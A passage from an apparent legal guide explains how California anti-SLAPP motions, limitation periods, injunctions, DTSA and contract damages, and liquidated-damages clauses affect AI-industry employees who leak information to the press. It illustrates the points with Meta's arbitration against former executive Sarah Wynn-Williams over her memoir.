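An employee sued by the company in California can ask the judge to throw out the claims early by filing an anti-SLAPP motion under section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") is a suit that punishes someone for speaking on a public issue. The judge decides the motion in two steps.

1. The employee shows that the claim arises from speech or related conduct in connection with a public issue.
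2. If she does, the company has to show that its claim has at least minimal merit. It needs evidence that, if a jury believed it, would support a judgment in its favor.

The employee in disclosure A, who told a reporter that managers had overruled staff objections to a release, would probably pass the first step because the safety of a powerful model is a public issue. The second step would be harder. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court wrote that someone who has validly promised not to speak has in effect given up the statute's protection if she breaks that promise. A signed agreement, an admission that she called the reporter and some evidence of harm could be enough to defeat her motion.

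The motion is more useful against a company that sued on suspicion alone. It normally halts discovery, so the company has to produce its evidence before it can search her messages or question her, though the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. The company has to pay her attorney fees for the motion if she wins, but she has to pay the company's if she loses and the judge finds the motion frivolous.

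Even a strong motion may not dispose of the whole case. In *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a motion can defeat a claim only if the speech itself is the alleged wrong. A claim that an employee copied files from a restricted folder, as in disclosure C, might survive because the alleged wrong is the copying. The statute also does not protect conduct that is illegal as a matter of law.

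California's anti-SLAPP statute does not apply to federal claims, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2010). An employee could use the statute to get a California contract claim thrown out and still face a claim under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act over the same leak.

For technology workers, the most important limit of California's anti-SLAPP statute is that it does not cover claims in arbitration, as a state appeals court held in *Sheppard v. Lightpost Museum Fund* (2006). An employee who signed an arbitration clause may therefore be unable to file an anti-SLAPP motion, and so lose the pause in discovery and the right to fees that come with it.

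### Time limits

A company has three years to bring a trade secret claim under either the DTSA or California law, starting when it discovers the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If the leak leads to a newspaper story, that period will usually start when the story is published.

California's four-year limit for breach of a written contract normally runs from the breach, though courts sometimes start it later if the breach was secret and the company could not reasonably have discovered it. If an employee leaked a trade secret on June 1, 2026 and a newspaper printed it that day, the company would usually have until about June 1, 2029 to bring trade secret claims and June 1, 2030 to sue for breach of contract.

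These time limits normally still apply when the company doesn't know the source's name, because it can sue a Doe defendant. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris Industries* (1994), however, the California Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception where a defendant intentionally concealed her identity and the plaintiff could not discover it with reasonable diligence.

### Court orders against further disclosure

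A company that acts before publication will want an injunction, a court order forbidding the employee to disclose anything more. The court can fine or jail her for contempt if she disobeys. The DTSA allows injunctions against actual or threatened misappropriation, and a judge can also order her to return documents.

The First Amendment limits injunctions against publishing trade secrets. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a judge may forbid someone to publish a trade secret, but it stressed that the technical information in that case contributed little to any public debate. The order later failed in the lower court because the secret had already spread across the internet. An injunction is therefore of little use for information that a newspaper has already printed, though it can still protect leaked material that the newspaper left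 out.

An order against the publisher is much harder to get. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website owner from publishing Ford's internal documents, even though the owner probably knew that the employees who supplied them were breaking their promises.

### How courts calculate damages

The DTSA offers several kinds of monetary award.

| Award | What it covers | Likely dispute in a press case |
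|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | What the misappropriation cost the company | Whether the leak caused the loss |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendant's gain, if the actual loss does not already include it | An unpaid source usually gained nothing |
| Reasonable royalty, instead of the first two | A fair price for the unauthorized disclosure or use | Nobody buys a license to give secrets to a newspaper |
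| Exemplary damages | Up to twice the damages above | Whether she acted willfully and maliciously |
| Attorney fees | The company's reasonable legal costs | The same |

A reasonable royalty could be the most dangerous of these for an unpaid source, because it does not depend on her making any money. An expert might base it on what a competitor would have paid to learn a new model's architecture. The source would argue that this price has nothing to do with a newspaper article, particularly if the newspaper never printed the design. California's statute allows a royalty only if the company cannot prove either its own loss or the source's enrichment.

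Actual loss is hard to prove because a news story can hurt a company in several ways at once, and customers may leave for unrelated reasons. Suppose a newspaper reports that a model failed a safety test, and three customers cancel. They may have left because of the failure, a cheaper rival or an outage the same week. Even if the story was the reason, the employee can argue that the customers objected to the model, and that the company had no right to keep their business by hiding the failure.

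A fall in the share price is also weak evidence of loss, because it measures what shareholders lost rather than what the company lost, and the price may recover. The company has a much better case if a competitor used the leaked information to build a product or launch one sooner, since an expert can estimate the lost sales.

Damages are also hard to prove in a contract claim, because California requires them to be clearly ascertainable. The state does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone. If the company wins on both its contract and trade secret claims, it cannot collect twice for the same loss.

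For example, suppose the newspaper in disclosure B prints the architecture, and the company proves that a competitor copied it and took business worth $500,000 in profit. If the court finds that the researcher acted willfully and maliciously, it can add up to twice that amount:

$500,000 + (2 × $500,000) = $1,500,000

The employer can also recover attorney fees, which in a trade secret case can exceed the loss. If it left the required notice of DTSA immunity out of the employee's agreement, the maximum DTSA award falls to $500,000, with no fees. The missing notice does not limit an award under California's statute.

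These sums are maximums, and few cases reach an award. Apple's suits against Andrew Aude and Simon Lancaster both ended in settlements, so no court calculated what either leak had cost Apple.

### Fixed sums for each breach

A company can avoid having to prove its loss by writing a price for each breach into the contract. Lawyers call this liquidated damages. If an agreement sets $50,000 for each disparaging statement and a former employee makes six, she owes:

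6 × $50,000 = $300,000

The company does not have to show that any of the six cost it money, but the clause must be enforceable. Under section 1671(b) of the California Civil Code, a clause like this is valid unless the challenger proves that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the California Supreme Court explained that a sum is an unenforceable penalty if it bears no reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated.

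The company would argue that harm to a reputation is hard to measure, which is a good reason to agree on a figure in advance. The employee would point out that under the clause she would owe the same $50,000 for a rude remark to a friend as for an interview on national television. That suggests the company chose the number to frighten people rather than to estimate its loss. Evidence that nobody tried to estimate the loss would help her case.

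They might also disagree about the number of breaches. Six criticisms in one interview could count as six breaches or one, depending on the wording, a difference of $250,000.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta is claiming $50,000 per breach from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive. The dispute concerns a non-disparagement clause and a memoir she published under her own name, so Meta did not have to identify the source, and no trade secret is at issue. It still shows how a technology company can use an exit agreement and an arbitration clause against a former employee.

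#### The 2017 agreement

Wynn-Williams worked on global public policy at Facebook (now Meta) from 2011 until the company fired her in August 2017. She says she was gathering evidence for an investigation into sexual harassment by her boss, Joel Kaplan. The company had told her a month earlier that it had found no misconduct by him. A Meta spokesman has said the company fired her for poor performance and toxic behavior.

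She signed a severance agreement that September. Selendy Gay, one of her law firms, later quoted the agreement's main terms in a court filing, *Complaint* (2026). She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its officers or its products, and agreed to arbitrate disputes over the agreement. The company also promised not to issue disparaging statements about her.

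Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress, because she was seriously ill and needed the health coverage, and the company owed her more than $300,000 in expenses. Meta points to the money she accepted, which *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) put at $780,000.

#### The emergency award

Sarah Wynn-Williams's book *Careless People* accuses Meta's leaders of sexual harassment, courting the Chinese government and other misconduct. On March 7, 2025, shortly before its publication, Meta asked the American Arbitration Association for an emergency order against her and her publisher. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing four days later without her. Her lawyers say Meta had sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years.

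On March 12, Gowen barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and ordered her to retract earlier criticism as far as she could. He ruled that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He could not stop the publisher, which had never signed the agreement. According to her complaint, as reported by PPC Land, the order applies whether or not she believes her statements are true.

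She asked Gowen to withdraw the order, and he refused on March 31. According to Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. Nine days later she testified at a Senate hearing. The book reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list, so the order did not keep her account from the public.

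#### The money Meta wants

In the arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, along with compensatory and punitive damages and some of her income from the book. In March 2026 it also asked a second arbitrator, who is handling the full case, to punish her for violating the emergency order. It asked for $1,500 per violation, its attorney fees, and her income from several public events in Britain. Her lawyers say she did not mention Meta or the book at any of those events.

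The second arbitrator did not rule on that request. Her lawyers say he warned her in April that she would violate the order if she chose to appear anywhere she should know the book would be on sale and her presence was likely to encourage sales. On May 31, she sat silently through her own panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked for further sanctions over that appearance too, citing press reports that sales had risen.

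#### Her lawsuit

Wynn-Williams sued in federal court in San Francisco on June 25, 2026. She argued that the emergency order violated the First Amendment because no court could have imposed it. She also relied on a 2022 federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims stay out of arbitration, and on Meta's public promises about arbitration and non-disparagement terms. Meta replied that she was using the courts "to sell books" and that an arbitrator had already found that the book broke her agreement (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta's second claim overstates the ruling, which was interim and which Gowen made after hearing only from Meta.

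On September 4 the judge ruled against the former Facebook executive. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge found she had waived her challenge by "thoroughly" taking part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. According to the article, the judge based the decision on her delay rather than on whether the order violated her right to free speech.

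The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. As of December 5, no public result had turned up, including any ruling on whether the $50,000 clause is a penalty. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described the former employee as still under the order on December 4 and quoted a recent essay in which she wrote that she feared being "crushed and bankrupted".

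An AI employee who signed similar terms could face the same kind of case after a single critical interview. She could not file an anti-SLAPP motion in the arbitration, and without a harassment claim she could not use the 2022 law to avoid arbitration. Living abroad might not protect her. Wynn-Williams lives in London, but Britain and the United States belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. Meta could therefore find it easier to collect a final award against her in Britain than an American court judgment, though an English judge could refuse to enforce the award on public-policy grounds.
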